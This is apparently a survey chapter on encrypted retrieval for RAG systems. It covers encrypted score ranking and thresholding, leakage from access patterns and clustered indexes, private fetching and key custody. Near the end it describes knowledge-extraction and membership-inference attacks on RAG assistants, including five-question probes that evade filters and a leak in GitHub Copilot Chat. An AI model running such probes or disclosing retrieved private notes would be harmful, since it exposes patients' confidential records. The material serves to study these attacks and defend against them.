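If nobody is to see the scores, the server has to approximate the jump from 0 to 1. One building block that Mazzone and colleagues take from earlier work is the polynomial

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{16}\left(35x-35x^3+21x^5-5x^7\right).$$

It pushes any number between 0 and 1 closer to 1, and any number between −1 and 0 closer to −1. The server applies it repeatedly to the difference between two scores. A difference of 0.5 becomes 0.859 after one round and 0.999 after two. The server then adds 1 and halves the result to get $b$.

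A difference of 0.01 takes seven rounds, growing to 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.23, 0.47, 0.83 and finally 0.997. Each round uses three levels of multiplicative depth, so telling apart scores that differ by 0.01 takes 21 levels, compared with six for a difference of 0.5. Mazzone and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by mixing in a second polynomial that is steeper near zero, and for short lists they use a single polynomial of high degree. But no choice of polynomial works for every pair. *SoK* (2025), a survey of homomorphic encryption for AI computation, notes that these approximations work only outside a small interval around zero and that reducing the error requires a higher degree. This is a problem for search because the passages competing for tenth place tend to have nearly equal scores. Homomorphic schemes for whole numbers can compare them exactly, but according to the survey, their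 comparison polynomials either grow exponentially with the number of binary digits or need a special encoding that fits poorly with the rest of the computation.

Mazzone and colleagues rank the scores by comparing every score with every other at the same time. For three scores, the server uses rotations and masks to build two lists of nine. The first list repeats the whole sequence of scores three times, and the second repeats each score three times before moving to the next. Comparing the lists slot by slot covers all pairs in one evaluation of the polynomial. Adding up the results for each score gives the number of others it beats. If the scores are 0.72, 0.55 and 0.80, the counts are one, zero and two. Another polynomial, the indicator function, then gives a value near 1 for ranks in a chosen range and near 0 for the rest. The server ends up with an encrypted mask that marks the top $k$,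 but it learns nothing about which scores they are.

This method ranked 128 numbers in 5.76 seconds on a server with 32 processor cores, and fully sorted them in 79 seconds. Older methods took minutes just to find the largest of 128. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. With a single processor thread, finding the smallest of 128 numbers took 32 seconds, while finding the smallest of 1,024, eight times as many, took 1,994 seconds, 62 times as long. The numbers in these tests were random and spread evenly over an interval. Similarity scores bunch together near the cut-off, so a search would probably need a higher degree and more time to be as reliable.

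When two scores tie for second and third place, both get the rank 2.5, so an indicator that tests for rank 2 or rank 3 can miss them. Mazzone and colleagues correct this by spreading tied scores over the places they share, which makes ranking about a quarter slower on lists of more than 256 items.

### GoldenRetriever

GoldenRetriever selects every document whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, rather than ranking the documents. It tests each document once without comparing it to the others, so the work grows in proportion to the number of documents. Gao and colleagues divide the steps between the client, the retrieval server and the language-model server, which holds the secret key.

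1. The client embeds the question, encrypts the vector with the language-model server's public key and sends it to the retrieval server. The client sends nothing else.
2. The retrieval server multiplies the encrypted vector by its readable document vectors and gets one encrypted score per document.
3. It subtracts the threshold from each score and applies the indicator function from Mazzone and colleagues. The result is an encrypted mask with one value per document.
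4. It applies another polynomial that pushes the mask values much closer to exactly 0 or 1.
5. It stores each document as a row of token IDs, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It multiplies every row by that document's mask value and sends the whole table on, including the rows it has blanked out.
6. The language-model server decrypts the table, rounds each entry to a whole number and reads the documents that are left.

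The retrieval server does the same work and sends a table of the same size for every question, so it does not even learn how many documents passed. Because the server can read the corpus, the design suits the publisher's clinical reference but not the clinic's own notes.

Gao and colleagues tested it with 50 questions and 100 candidate documents per question, on a machine with 20 processor cores and no graphics processor. All three methods they compared found every relevant document and recovered every token.

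| Method | Seconds per question |
|---|---|
| No encryption | 3.7 |
| Encrypted, with threshold | 1,051.8 |
| Encrypted, with ranking | 16,579.9 |

Processing a question takes about 17 and a half minutes (1,052 seconds) with the threshold and more than four and a half hours with ranking. With the threshold, computing the scores takes 335 seconds and decrypting and rebuilding the documents takes 528. Selection, which was supposed to be the hard part, takes only 178 seconds to apply the threshold and sharpen the mask.

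The threshold's sixteenfold speed advantage over ranking is probably exaggerated. If the other stages took about as long in both versions, ranking 100 scores took more than four hours, yet Mazzone and colleagues sort 128 numbers in 79 seconds. Their machine had more cores, and their ciphertexts did not have to reserve depth for masking documents afterwards, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of about 200. A better implementation of ranking might therefore be much closer in speed to the threshold. The threshold should still be faster on long lists because it avoids comparing pairs of scores.

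Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 raised the time to 4,361 seconds, an increase of about 3.7 seconds per additional document. At that rate, searching 8.8 million passages for one question would take more than a year. GoldenRetriever can therefore only be the last stage of a search, after another method has narrowed the corpus to a short list. That earlier stage would also have to protect the question.

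The tests were also easy. Each set of 100 candidates contained two relevant documents, and the other 98 came from unrelated questions. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 each selected two documents on average and missed no relevant ones, so no irrelevant document can have scored above 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 missed half of the relevant documents. The clinic's relevant and irrelevant notes would not separate so cleanly by score. A top-10 search always returns ten passages, but a threshold search might return forty notes that score just above the threshold for a question about rashes after lamotrigine, and none for a question in unusual wording. Somebody also has to set the threshold before seeing any scores.

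### How exact the mask has to be

A small error in a similarity score is usually harmless, but a small error in a token ID is not. Token 41,307 and token 41,308 are different words, and there is no reason for them to be related. The language-model server recovers a selected document correctly only if each masked ID is within 0.5 of the true one. If $m$ is the mask value, $x$ the token ID and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, this means

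$$|mx-x|<0.5 \quad\text{for every } x<V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |m-1|<\frac{0.5}{V}.$$

Gao and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 60,000, so the error in the mask has to stay below $0.5/60{,}000\approx 8.3\times10^{-6}$. (They print $8.33\times10^{-7}$, which is ten times too small.) In their measurements, the indicator function leaves errors of about 0.02, which is far above this limit and would shift token 41,307 by up to 826 places.

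The sharpening polynomial deals with this:

$$p(x)=35x^4-84x^5+70x^6-20x^7.$$

It maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and its first three derivatives are zero at both points. The curve is therefore almost flat there, and a small error in the input hardly changes the output. Near 0 the term $35x^4$ dominates, and the curve has the same shape near 1. An error of $\epsilon$ shrinks to about $35\epsilon^4$:

$$35\times0.02^4=35\times1.6\times10^{-7}=5.6\times10^{-6}.$$

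This error is below $8.3\times10^{-6}$, so the method works, though the margin is small. Gao and colleagues leave out the factor of 35 in their estimate and describe the result as sufficient up to a moderate constant. They also print too small a tolerance, which the correct error would exceed by a factor of almost seven. These two mistakes happen to cancel. In their measurements every token came back intact, which agrees with the corrected calculation.

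The margin is small. Raising the initial error from 0.02 to 0.025 would leave an error of about $1.4\times10^{-5}$ after sharpening, enough to corrupt tokens with IDs above roughly 37,000. A vocabulary of 128,000 would lower the tolerance to $3.9\times10^{-6}$, and the polynomial would fail even at the original error of 0.02. Gao and colleagues recommend a higher-degree polynomial for larger vocabularies, which uses more multiplicative depth.

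Sharpening does not solve the problem of documents that score very close to the threshold. The indicator function is a smooth curve, so these documents get mask values between 0 and 1. Sharpening leaves a value of exactly 0.5 unchanged, since $p(0.5)=0.5$, and the language-model server would receive a document with every token ID halved. Even a mask value of 0.9 rises only to 0.997, which turns token 10,000 into token 9,973. A borderline document therefore arrives as a string of unrelated words. This problem was unlikely to appear in the tests, because the irrelevant documents all scored far below the threshold.

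The blanked rows also contain a trace of the rejected documents. Each rejected document's mask value is tiny but not exactly zero, so before rounding, its row holds very small numbers proportional to its token IDs. If these numbers can be distinguished from CKKS noise, whoever runs the language-model server might be able to recover parts of those documents. This would matter to a publisher that charges for access to each document.

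### When small errors change the results

When the client ranks the scores, the only new error comes from CKKS noise, which is small. In 400 test questions against a million Wikipedia passages, the largest error Kurilenko found in any score was 0.000033. Noise this small can still swap two passages that are almost tied. If the true scores are 0.81240 and 0.81236, and noise lowers the first and raises the second by 0.00003, the client sees 0.81237 and 0.81239 and ranks the passages in the wrong order.

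According to Kurilenko, the client gets the right ten passages if no score is off by more than $\epsilon$ and the gap between the tenth and eleventh true scores is greater than $2\epsilon$. In the worst case, each score moves by $\epsilon$ towards the other, which is not enough to close the gap. Errors smaller than half the gap between two scores therefore cannot reverse their order, although Li and colleagues write that they can.

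A gap of 0.000066 is therefore enough for Kurilenko's system. The order of the top ten matched the unencrypted ranking for 96.25% of the questions, and the top ten contained the same passages for 98.5%. A change in the first-place passage affected the accuracy score for one question out of 400. Kurilenko also tested the system on six standard retrieval collections with human relevance judgements. On five of them, the change in quality was too small to matter by a limit set before the final analysis. The sixth narrowly missed that limit and was inconclusive. Choosing the candidates harmed the results much more than encrypting the scores did, since the list of 100 candidates omitted the right passage for 6.5% of the questions.

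Most such swaps make no difference to a language model's answer. If the third and fourth passages trade places, the model still receives both, though their order might affect its answer a little. If the model receives only the top ten, a swap between tenth and eleventh place changes which passages it gets, but those two are about equally close to the question and often equally useful.

The exception is when passages with similar scores contain different information. An embedding captures what a text is about much better than whether it is right. A note that records a rash after lamotrigine and a later note that attributes the same rash to measles could have almost identical scores. If the search returns ten passages and the later note ranks eleventh, the doctor gets a wrong answer supported by a real note. An ordinary search can drop that note too, but each encryption uses fresh random noise,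 so the same question asked twice can return different passages when two scores are close enough.

Errors can do more harm before the final ranking. In a clustered index, the client first ranks centroids, and if an error swaps two nearly tied centroids, the search goes to a different cluster. The search can then miss several true neighbours, including some whose scores were not close to tied.

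## What is still exposed when every vector is encrypted?

A server that scores encrypted vectors cannot read the question, the passages or the scores, but it can still count the ciphertexts it stores, record when each request arrives and see which ciphertexts it processes for that request. Cryptographers call this information "leakage". Removing it takes extra time and storage, so designers usually accept some leakage and try to prove that the server learns nothing else.

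### What a security proof promises

Such a proof starts from a leakage function, which explicitly lists what the server may learn. For a corpus $D$ and questions $q_1,\dots,q_t$, $\mathcal{L}(D,q_1,\dots,q_t)$ might give the number of stored passages and the record numbers accessed for each question.

Boldyreva, Gui and Warinschi (2024), in *Understanding Leakage in Searchable Encryption*, describe the usual test, which compares two situations. In the real one, the server runs the protocol and sees every ciphertext and message. In the simulated one, a program called the simulator makes up the ciphertexts and messages. The simulator has no secret key and sees neither the corpus nor the questions, only the output of $\mathcal{L}$. An adversary $A$ looks at the result and answers 0 or 1. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient adversary, some efficient simulator makes the difference

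$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\text{real})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{simulated})=1]\bigr|$$

negligibly small. A server that could extract more than $\mathcal{L}$ from the real messages could use the extra information to spot the fakes. Passing the test therefore means that the permitted leakage alone would be enough to produce everything the server sees.

Suppose the clinic encrypts seven notes separately and fetches them by number. The leakage function gives the length of each note, the numbers of the notes fetched for each question and the time of each request. The simulator generates seven random strings of the right lengths and returns strings 3 and 7 when the clinic requests notes 3 and 7. Properly encrypted notes also look random, so the server cannot distinguish them from the simulator's strings, and the proof holds. But suppose an HIV specialist works at the clinic only on Thursdays, and the clinic fetches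 notes 3 and 7 only on Thursdays. An employee of the provider who knows the rota can guess what those notes are about. The guess doesn't contradict the proof, because it uses only permitted leakage and outside knowledge.

"Provably secure" means little until one has read the leakage function. If that function output the whole corpus and every question, even a server that stored everything in plaintext would count as provably secure, because the simulator could copy the function's output.

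Boldyreva and colleagues object that the adversary in this test only has to output one bit, which has almost nothing to do with exploiting the leakage. They propose choosing a payoff for the attacker, such as the share of questions identified correctly, and comparing the attacker's expected gain with the leakage to the expected gain under an ideal scheme that leaks nothing. A clinic could do more with the statement, for example, that a provider can identify 20% of its questions, against 2% by guessing, than with a formal list of leaked quantities. The payoff has to be chosen with some care, because they found one for which the standard proof did not carry over from the simulated situation to the real one, although it does for a wide class of practical payoffs.

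Some papers list what their systems leak without proving that the list is complete. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) describe an encrypted search limited to records within a numerical range, such as notes from certain years. They rely on existing proofs for their two encryption methods and compile by hand a list of what the combined system reveals. It includes the number and dimension of the vectors, the full structure of the graph indexes, the records in each index, the path of every search and the final results. The server can also work out which records fall within the requested range, though not the range itself. This disclosure is unusually frank, but a list compiled by hand can omit something, and cryptographers normally find such omissions when they try to build the simulator and fail.

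### What the server sees during a search

For the clinic's encrypted notes, the provider may be able to observe the following:

| Visible information | Where it shows | What the provider might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus size | Number and size of the ciphertexts | How many notes the clinic has and how fast it adds more |
| Vector dimension | Layout of the ciphertexts | Which embedding model the clinic uses |
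| Timing | Arrival of requests and gaps between rounds | Which appointment prompted a question |
| Result volume | Number and length of the passages sent back | Whether the topic is common in the notes |
| Access pattern | Records or groups that a question touches | Which notes concern related subjects |
| Search pattern | Questions that match or resemble earlier ones | Which subjects come up most often |

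The clinic can partly hide several of these with little overhead. Padding vectors with zeros to 1,024 coordinates, as Kurilenko's system does, makes a 672-coordinate model look like a 768-coordinate one. Always returning ten passages of equal length hides the result volume. Timing is harder to hide because the clinic would have to send dummy questions around the clock or delay the real ones. Formal definitions of leakage often omit timing. For example, the definition in *Obfuscated Access and Search Patterns in Searchable Encryption* (Shang, Oya and colleagues, 2021) covers document lengths and access and search patterns but omits the time of a request.

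That definition comes from searchable encryption, an older field that mostly deals with keyword search over encrypted files. Chase and Kamara (2011), in *Structured Encryption and Controlled Disclosure*, extended the approach to other kinds of data, including graphs. The field writes both patterns as tables of ones and zeros. In the access pattern $\Pi$, the entry $\Pi[i,j]$ is 1 if question $i$ touches record $j$. In the search pattern $\Phi$, the entry $\Phi[i,j]$ is 1 if questions $i$ and $j$ are the same. Here is $\Pi$ for five questions that each return three of seven medical notes:

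| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 | Note 6 | Note 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Homomorphic encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so two encryptions of the same question look unrelated. But if the doctor asks question 4 again next week, the server accesses notes 5, 6 and 7 again, and the two identical rows show the repetition. With embeddings, a reworded question also leads the server to many of the same notes. A system that reveals its access pattern therefore also reveals much of its search pattern.

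### Why repeated questions matter

A single row of the table reveals little, but a year of rows shows how often each subject comes up, and an outsider can easily guess some of those frequencies. If one set of notes is rarely retrieved in summer but often retrieved every October, it may well concern flu vaccination.

According to Shang and colleagues, Islam and others showed in 2012 that a server could identify keyword queries from the access pattern with more than 90% accuracy. The server had to know some statistics about the database and the content of a small share of the queries. Later attacks use a known part of the documents, or combine the search pattern with knowledge of the client's habits.

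The 90% figure depends heavily on what the attacker knows beforehand. *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) describes practical limitations of the 2012 attack and a well-known 2015 attack, with emphasis on the known-data rate, the fraction of the client's data that an attacker must already have. It also presents four new attacks that rely on much weaker assumptions, so the early attacks' limitations are not a good reason to tolerate the leakage.

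Reducing leakage without eliminating it has also had mixed results. SEAL, a keyword search scheme with adjustable leakage, came with a security proof and experiments showing resistance to query recovery. Boldyreva and colleagues recount that Oya and Kerschbaum later identified 23% of 500 queries to a SEAL-protected collection of 30,109 emails. The attacker knew roughly how often people search for each word and how the words are distributed in the emails.

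Adding false records to the results does not help much if the server sees the same false records every time. A 2018 scheme that Shang and colleagues criticise distorts the index once, before upload, so a repeated keyword gives the same distorted row and the server can still count repetitions. Shang and colleagues' scheme draws a new distortion for every query, which substantially reduced the success of four known attacks. Searching 30,000 documents with it can take 30 minutes, although the server can split the work across many processors.

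### Sorting notes that nobody can read

Keyword attacks do not transfer directly to embeddings, because two questions on one subject can return different records. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, found another way in. Vector search returns records that resemble the question, so records that keep appearing together probably resemble each other. The table of seven notes above is their example. For notes $j$ and $\ell$, let $Q_j$ and $Q_\ell$ be the sets of questions that returned each one. The link between them has the weight

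$$W_{j\ell}=\frac{|Q_j\cap Q_\ell|}{|Q_j\cup Q_\ell|}.$$

Notes 5 and 6 always appear together, so their weight is 1. Notes 1 and 2 were returned together for two of the three questions that returned either, so their weight is 2/3. Notes 4 and 5 were returned together for one question out of four, so their weight is 1/4. A standard clustering method then separates notes 1 to 4 from notes 5 to 7.

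The server now has two unlabeled groups of notes. If its operator knows that note 2 is about cardiology and note 6 is about dermatology, the operator can label the other notes by their links to these two, and can label the questions as well. Question 5 returned one note from the cardiology group and two from the dermatology group, so it was probably about skin.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three text collections and one image collection. The server observed 2,000 questions, each returning 100 records, and had the categories of 1% of all records. The table gives the percentages of records that it labelled correctly.

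| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the commonest category | Copying the nearest known record | Full attack, records | Full attack, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 45.1 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8 | 57.1 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
| MedMCQA (medical) | 21 | 9.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 20.3 |

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the leakage itself, since copying the label of the nearest known record does almost as well as the full attack. After observing only 100 questions, the server labelled 80.0% of the news records it had seen and 32.8% of the medical ones.

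The attack is much weaker without known records. Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling the groups using only statistics, by matching the largest group to the most common category and so on. This correctly labelled 66.9% of the news records but only 7.3% of the medical ones, which is worse than always guessing the most common category. Published diagnosis rates would probably not be enough to label the clinic's notes. But a former employee might remember 100 of the 10,000 notes, which is 1%.

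The attack recovers only broad categories. It could reveal that a question concerned dermatology, but not that a particular patient developed a rash after lamotrigine. The attack also generally did worse when each search returned fewer records, and a RAG system usually fetches about ten passages, not 100.

Inaccurate search offers little protection. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a real encrypted index that missed between 23% and 31% of the true neighbours, the attack's accuracy with known records fell by less than one percentage point. Replacing the record numbers with fixed pseudonyms does not help either, because the links between records stay the same. Giving every record a new pseudonym after each batch of 50 to 500 questions did weaken the attack, because the server could not connect one batch with the next. That test assumed the server could not link old and new pseudonyms.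 Oblivious RAM, which Compass uses, prevents such linking.

When a system leaves the vectors readable, the server can learn about a question without an attack. Kurilenko's client identifies 100 candidate passages to the server for every question, and the server can read their vectors. By averaging them, it can get a fair idea of the question's subject, however well the question is encrypted.

### Fetching the text

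After the search, the client usually has only the numbers of the passages it wants. If it requests passages 41, 97 and 380 in an ordinary download, the server learns the search result that the encryption was supposed to hide. The publisher of a clinical reference can read those passages, which reveal nearly as much as the question itself. The clinic's own provider can't read the encrypted notes, but with each download it learns more about which notes the clinic retrieves (the access pattern).

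Januszewicz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGtime-PIANO*, close this gap with private information retrieval (PIR), which fetches a record without revealing to the server which one. A question goes through these steps:

1. The client encrypts the question's vector, and the server scores it under homomorphic encryption against the centroids of a clustered index.
2. From the resulting ranking, the client picks the clusters to search and fetches their embeddings through PIR.
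3. The client ranks those embeddings and fetches the best documents through further PIR requests.

The server still sees when a question arrives and can count the PIR requests, but it doesn't learn the question, the distances or what the client retrieved. The client should make the same number of requests every time, because fetching ten documents for one question and three for another would reveal something about the results.

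This design also gives the client the embeddings of whole clusters, including those of many passages it never opens. This is harmless when the clinic searches its own notes, but a publisher that sells access document by document would be giving customers vectors they could use to reconstruct some of the text.

Latency measured only up to the list of results is misleading because the private fetch also takes time. *PIR-RAG* (2025) proposes measuring "RAG-Ready Latency", the time until the text itself is ready for the language model. Its system avoids a separate fetch by retrieving all the documents in a cluster at once. In a collection like the one Kermarrec and colleagues use, a cluster of 3,000 passages of about 320 characters each would come to roughly 1 MB before any cryptographic overhead. Retrieving a whole cluster is manageable for short web passages but much less so for full clinical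 documents. A client that fetches only one cluster also misses every relevant passage in the neighbouring ones.

*SecureRAG*, presented at a workshop on generative AI for health, also separates search from document fetching, but mainly to control who can read which documents. The clinic's receptionist and its dermatologist might search the same corpus but have different rights to read it. Homomorphic encryption can't enforce this difference, since whoever holds the secret key can decrypt everything encrypted under it. SecureRAG therefore uses homomorphic encryption only for the search and protects the documents with attribute-based encryption. Each document has a rule, such as "physician and dermatology", and a key decrypts the document only if the key holder's attributes satisfy that rule.

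Attribute-based encryption does not by itself hide which document someone downloads, so it can complement PIR but not replace it. The search must also follow the same access rules as the documents. Otherwise the receptionist could search for a patient's name with "HIV" and learn a good deal from a very high score without being able to open the note. SecureRAG reportedly adds 0.05 seconds, but that figure is unlikely to hold for a search over millions of passages, since Kurilenko's server needs more than four times as long just to score 100 candidates.

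### Who holds the key

In the simplest arrangement, the clinic keeps the only secret key, but this becomes harder once many people search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give every authorised user the complete secret keys and assume that all of them are honest, so one stolen laptop could expose the entire corpus to anyone who also has a copy of the server's data. *Privacy-Aware RAG* (2025) instead authenticates each user before retrieval and arranges the encryption keys in a hierarchy, so that each user can open only their own knowledge base. A stolen key exposes less, but the clinic has to issue, replace and revoke many keys.

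Other designs give the key to a second company. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare their system with three alternatives in which an auxiliary server decrypts intermediate results, and all three are private only if that server never colludes with the main one. The same condition applies to GoldenRetriever, where the operator of the language model holds the key. The model has to receive the doctor's question to answer it, so even without the key, the operator could forward the question to the company that stores the corpus.

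Large cloud companies sell both vector storage and hosted language models. If a clinic buys both from the same company, that company has both the ciphertexts and the key, so homomorphic encryption gives the clinic no protection from it.

### Where the answer is written

Even if the clinic keeps the key, some model has to read the retrieved notes. There are roughly three possibilities.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the question and the notes | Main drawback |
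|---|---|---|
| On the clinic's own machine | The clinic | The clinic needs the hardware and often settles for a smaller model |
| At a provider the clinic trusts | The clinic and that provider | A contract protects the text, not cryptography |
| At any provider, under encryption | The clinic | The computation is very slow |

Running the model locally fits best with encrypted retrieval, because the notes then never leave the clinic in readable form. The clinic can also get general advice from a stronger remote model on how to approach a type of question, then use a small local model to apply that advice to the actual notes. The remote model still receives everything in the request, so the clinic has to remove confidential details first.

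Trusting the model's operator makes sense if the clinic distrusts only the company that stores the corpus. For example, the clinic may have a strict confidentiality agreement with the operator and none with the storage company. But if the clinic trusts the operator with every note it retrieves, it might ask the operator to store the corpus too, which would make encrypted search unnecessary. The case for encryption is stronger when the corpus is large and each question exposes only a tiny part of it to the operator.

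Generating the answer under encryption would prevent the operator from reading the text. *Pisces*, by Liang, Song and colleagues, protects both the question and the documents during retrieval and can pass its results to a privately computed model. *SecureRAG* also works with language models adapted to homomorphic encryption. But many steps in a language model are not additions or multiplications, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials, as it does when comparing scores. It must also choose each token of the answer from tens of thousands of candidates. The server could instead send the candidates' encrypted scores to the client and let it choose, but this would require one network exchange per token.

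### What the model's answers give away

None of these arrangements prevents the model from revealing retrieved text to someone who is allowed to ask questions. If the clinic lets patients use its assistant, one of them can ask about other people's notes, and the model may include the contents of a note in its answer even if the search server handled only ciphertexts. Mu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, which classes homomorphic retrieval as input protection and treats leakage through answers as a problem that needs separate defences.

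In document extraction, the attacker tries to get the stored text itself. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides an extraction request into a part that steers the search towards the material the attacker wants and a part that tries to make the model reproduce what the search has found. The benchmark tests single requests and longer series, aimed at particular documents or at as much of the corpus as possible, against several kinds of defence. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a leak in a commercial product, CamoLeak, a vulnerability in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that exposed retrieved material.

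Their own study concerns membership inference, which tests whether a particular document is in the corpus. This can be harmful even though the attacker already has the document. If the corpus holds the files of an HIV clinic, for example, the presence of someone's referral letter is itself private information. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that an attacker can infer a document's presence even when the system never quotes any text.

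Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to write five ordinary-looking questions about the candidate document, then send them to the RAG system. They split each answer into single claims, and another model judges whether the document supports each one. Supported claims raise the document's score, and replies of "I don't know" lower it. Most earlier attacks send only one request per document, but filters easily recognise its fixed wording. The Interrogation Attack uses natural-sounding questions but needs about 30 yes-or-no questions per document. Five are enough for Nguyen and colleagues because the answer to an open question can contain several claims to check.

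AUC measures the attack's success. It is the probability that a randomly chosen document from the corpus scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On three public collections of medical and scientific texts, the attack reached an AUC of up to 0.991, compared with 0.915 for the Interrogation Attack. Adding noise to the answers, rewriting the questions and giving the model instructions did not stop it. With these defences, the AUC on one 14-billion-parameter model stayed around 0.90.

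The questions were also hard to detect. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught about 6% of them. A detector that looks for unusual similarity to a single stored document caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of legitimate questions, which would make it unusable in a clinic.

An attack with an AUC of 0.991 can still raise many false alarms when few of the tested documents are in the corpus. If an attacker tests 1,000 referral letters, only one of which is in the corpus, and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the result is about ten false alarms for one correct identification. The attack is more worrying when the attacker has a particular person in mind and already suspects that their letter is in the corpus. The attack may also be slightly stronger on private notes than on the public test collections, because a model can answer questions about a published paper from its training even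 when the paper is missing from the corpus.

The attacker may not need the exact document either. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) tested attackers who had only a paraphrase, on systems that retrieve worked examples to show the model. In many cases, the paper's two attacks were more robust to paraphrasing than three earlier ones. An existing defence that combines the model's responses to several prompts substantially reduced the leakage from one of the two.

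Access rules help against extraction if the system applies them before the model reads anything, because a model cannot repeat a note it never received. An instruction to keep the note confidential works only if the model obeys it every time. It is therefore better to check the user's access rights during retrieval, as SecureRAG does. That check does not help against a staff member who is allowed to search the whole corpus and has a neighbour's referral letter.

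## How much do clustered indexes reveal, and does padding help?

The attack by Zhang and colleagues uses the record numbers that a search returns. Many encrypted systems reveal coarser information, because the server sees which clusters the client opens but not which passages it wanted inside them. Kermarrec and colleagues benchmarked four encrypted schemes, and all except Tiptoe reveal the chosen clusters. Isozaki and colleagues measured how much a server can learn from these choices in their search over 1.39 billion image embeddings, and how much overhead it adds to hide the choices among decoys.

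### Two lists per question

Isozaki and colleagues' index has two levels. They first used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the vectors into a million small clusters, called leaves, with about 1,400 vectors each. They then assigned each leaf to the nearest of about 1,000 coarse cells, so a cell holds roughly 1,000 leaves.

For each question, the client selects 16 cells and then the best 32 or 64 leaves in them. The server always scores all the coarse centroids, so that step reveals nothing. But the client then has to send the server two lists of leaf numbers, first the roughly 18,000 leaves in its 16 cells and later the 32 or 64 whose vectors it needs.

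The leaf numbers are arbitrary, and the table that assigns leaves to cells stays with the client. This helps very little, because the client requests all of a cell's leaves together. Suppose cell A holds leaves 3, 8 and 11, cell B holds 5 and 6, and cell C holds 2 and 9. For one question, the client opens A and B, and the server sees requests for 3, 5, 6, 8 and 11. For the next, the client opens A and C, and the server sees requests for 2, 3, 8, 9 and 11. Leaves 3, 8 and 11 appeared both times, 5 and 6 only the first time, and 2 and 9 only the second, so the server can now sort all seven leaves into their cells.

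### A map from the access log

Isozaki and colleagues queried the database with 10,000 images they had kept out of it. Each query opened 16 cells and 64 leaves. They computed the lists in plaintext, which should make almost no difference because their encrypted scores matched the plaintext ones to about four decimal places.

Clusters that lie close together tend to open for the same questions. If $n_i$ questions opened cluster $i$, $n_j$ opened cluster $j$ and $c_{ij}$ opened both, the strength of the link between them is

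$$J_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}.$$

For example, if 100 questions opened one cell, 64 opened another and 40 opened both, the link is $40/80=0.5$. Neighbour recovery takes the ten clusters with the strongest links to a given cell and counts how many are among its ten true nearest neighbours. Parent recovery groups the leaves by their links and compares the result with the true cells. Its score, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if the server's grouping is no better than random. The last measure compares the average cosine similarity of two questions that opened the same cluster with that of two random questions.

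Isozaki and colleagues repeated the measurements on Deep1B, a standard benchmark of a billion image vectors with 96 coordinates each, compared with 512 in the main collection, DataComp-1B.

| Measure | DataComp-1B | Deep1B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of coarse cells recovered | 72% | 75% |
| Neighbours of leaves recovered | 22% | 14% |
| Grouping of leaves into cells (adjusted Rand index) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
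| Average cosine of two random questions | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Average cosine of two questions sharing a coarse cell | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Average cosine of two questions sharing a leaf | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Guessing would find about 1% of the coarse neighbours, so the server gets a fairly good map of how the coarse cells lie relative to one another. Its map of the leaves is much poorer, probably because the log records so few openings per leaf. Ten thousand questions produce 640,000 leaf openings, fewer than one for each of the million leaves, while the average coarse cell is opened 160 times. The 22% comes from a sample of about 4,000 well-connected leaves, and the 0.99 from the roughly 3,000 that were opened most often, so the server would know far less about a typical leaf.

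A small corpus gives less protection here than a huge one. If the clinic had 10,000 notes in 100 clusters and searched ten clusters per question, 1,000 questions would open each cluster 100 times on average. The provider could record all of these accesses within a few months.

The recovery figures for the two collections are close, so Isozaki and colleagues conclude that the leak comes from the routing, not the data. Two image collections indexed in the same way are weak evidence for that, but the mechanism does not depend on images, so text would probably behave similarly.

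The paper reports that two questions sharing a leaf are 1.57 times as similar as a random pair on DataComp-1B and 8.4 times as similar on Deep1B. Their cosine similarity is higher than a random pair's by 0.24 on DataComp-1B and by 0.52 on Deep1B, about twice as much. The ratios differ by more than that mainly because random pairs on Deep1B have a cosine near zero. These averages rest on a few hundred sampled pairs. Only about one pair of questions in a thousand shares a leaf, but 10,000 questions make 50 million pairs, so the server could pick out some 50,000 pairs that are probably about similar things.

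### From geometry to topics

The server may learn which leaves are close to each other, but not what topics they cover. For example, it may learn that leaf 5,310 is next to leaf 88,402, but not that both contain notes about skin. The server also has no vectors from which to reconstruct text.

Kermarrec and colleagues write that a server which knows or guesses the embedding model can label clusters with topics by comparing them with embeddings of public text. They did not test this, and their remark concerns a scheme whose server can compare distances between the stored vectors. A server with only an access log has less information. If it knows the model, it could embed a large public collection of medical text, divide it into the same number of cells and look for the arrangement that best matches the clinic's map. This might work for a corpus that resembles the public one, but a clinic's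 notes may be distributed differently.

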